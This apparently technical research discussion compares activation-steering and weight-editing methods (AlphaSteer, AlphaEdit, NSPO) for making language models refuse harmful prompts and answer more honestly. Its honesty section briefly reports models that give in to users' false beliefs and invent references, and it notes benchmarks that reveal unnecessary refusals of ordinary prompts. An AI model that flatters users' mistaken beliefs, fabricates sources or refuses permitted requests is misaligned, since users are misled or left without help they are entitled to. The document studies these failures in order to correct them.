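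With only 1,000 benign prompts, ability fell further, even though the guarantee for those prompts was exact. A thousand activations can span at most 1,000 directions, and P removes 1,638, so it removes every direction the sample uses. The damage therefore occurred because the sample didn't represent the other prompts that needed protection, not because of leakage. NSPO may have avoided this problem with a similar number of samples because it collects an input at every token instead of one per prompt.

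XSTest is also fairly lenient because it counts any attempt to answer as a pass, however bad. This may be why Qwen with the fixed vector passed 72 per cent of it while solving almost no maths problems. Sheng and colleagues didn't use OR-Bench, whose hard subset revealed unnecessary refusals in models edited with Steer2Edit.

### Traits wanted on every prompt

We want honesty in answers about drug doses, poems and mortgages, so there is no large class of ordinary prompts that an honesty edit should leave unchanged. If someone gave AlphaSteer an honesty vector and kept the same benign sample, gᵀh would be close to zero on ordinary questions, and the model would become more honest mainly when asked for something harmful.

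Removing ordinary questions from the preserved set helps only if their activations differ from those of the remaining prompts. If a target question resembles the benign test prompts, the edit can act on only 1 to 4 per cent of the squared length of the question's activation. The regression can compensate with a larger g, but as with AlphaEdit, an edit that relies on a small unprotected part of the activation can also have large effects on other prompts.

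An editor might do better by treating part of honesty as a conditional behaviour. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models made more mistakes when the user stated a false belief, and a human reader can at least recognise those prompts. The edit could target questions where the user is wrong, and the preserved set could contain questions where the user is right or gives no opinion. This would work only if "I think the answer is London" and "I think the answer is Paris" produced clearly different activations after a question about the capital of France. If the activations mostly represent that the user has an opinion, protecting the Paris prompt would block the edit on the London prompt.

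Before changing the model, an editor could check this by fitting g on half of the prompts and measuring gᵀh on the rest. Sheng and colleagues tested only refusal. The check would also miss dishonesty when the prompt contains no sign of it, such as an invented reference in response to an ordinary request for sources.

### Why AlphaSteer worked and the AlphaEdit test didn't

Sun and colleagues' AlphaEdit test also protected benign prompts and also targeted refusal, but refusal stayed at about 50 per cent. AlphaSteer's success on Llama 3.1 8B began from almost the same level, 48 per cent, so a lack of room for improvement isn't the reason. The two experiments differ in at least six ways:

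| | AlphaSteer | AlphaEdit test |
|---|---|---|
| Place of the change | Residual stream in several middle layers, during generation | One feed-forward matrix, a third of the way up |
| Wanted change | A refusal vector that works by itself | Outputs copied from refusals, never tested alone |
| Harmful prompts | 2,000, half of them from a jailbreak collection | Number and form not stated |
| Preserved set | About 14,000 prompts, some about when to decline | Alpaca instructions, number not stated |
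| Directions removed | 40% | Not stated |
| Strength | A multiplier set for each model | No multiplier |

The models differ too, since Sun and colleagues used the older LLaMA-2-7B-Chat.

Weight edits themselves are probably not the problem, because NSPO also confined its updates to an approximate null space and still changed the model's safety. But NSPO trained over many steps, and its benchmarks differ from the jailbreak attacks that Sun and colleagues used.

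It also seems less likely that the projector is too strict, because AlphaSteer still raised refusal by 34 points when P kept only a tenth of the directions. But that result is for activations in the residual stream, and the keys of a feed-forward matrix could behave differently.

The change each method tries to produce and the choice of layer are the more plausible explanations. Adding r as a fixed vector causes refusal nearly every time, so the regression in AlphaSteer only has to reproduce a change that already works. Sun and colleagues had no similar evidence that the outputs they copied cause refusal, and the single layer they changed may have little effect on it.

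A direct comparison would give AlphaEdit the same target as AlphaSteer. It would edit W in several middle layers to return its old output plus cr for each harmful prompt. W's output goes into the residual stream, so the edit would add r in almost the same place as AlphaSteer does. Running it with and without the projector would show which explanation is right. If refusal rose in both runs, the copied outputs or the single layer caused the earlier failure. If it rose only without the projector, Sun and colleagues were right that the constraint is too restrictive for this kind of weight edit.
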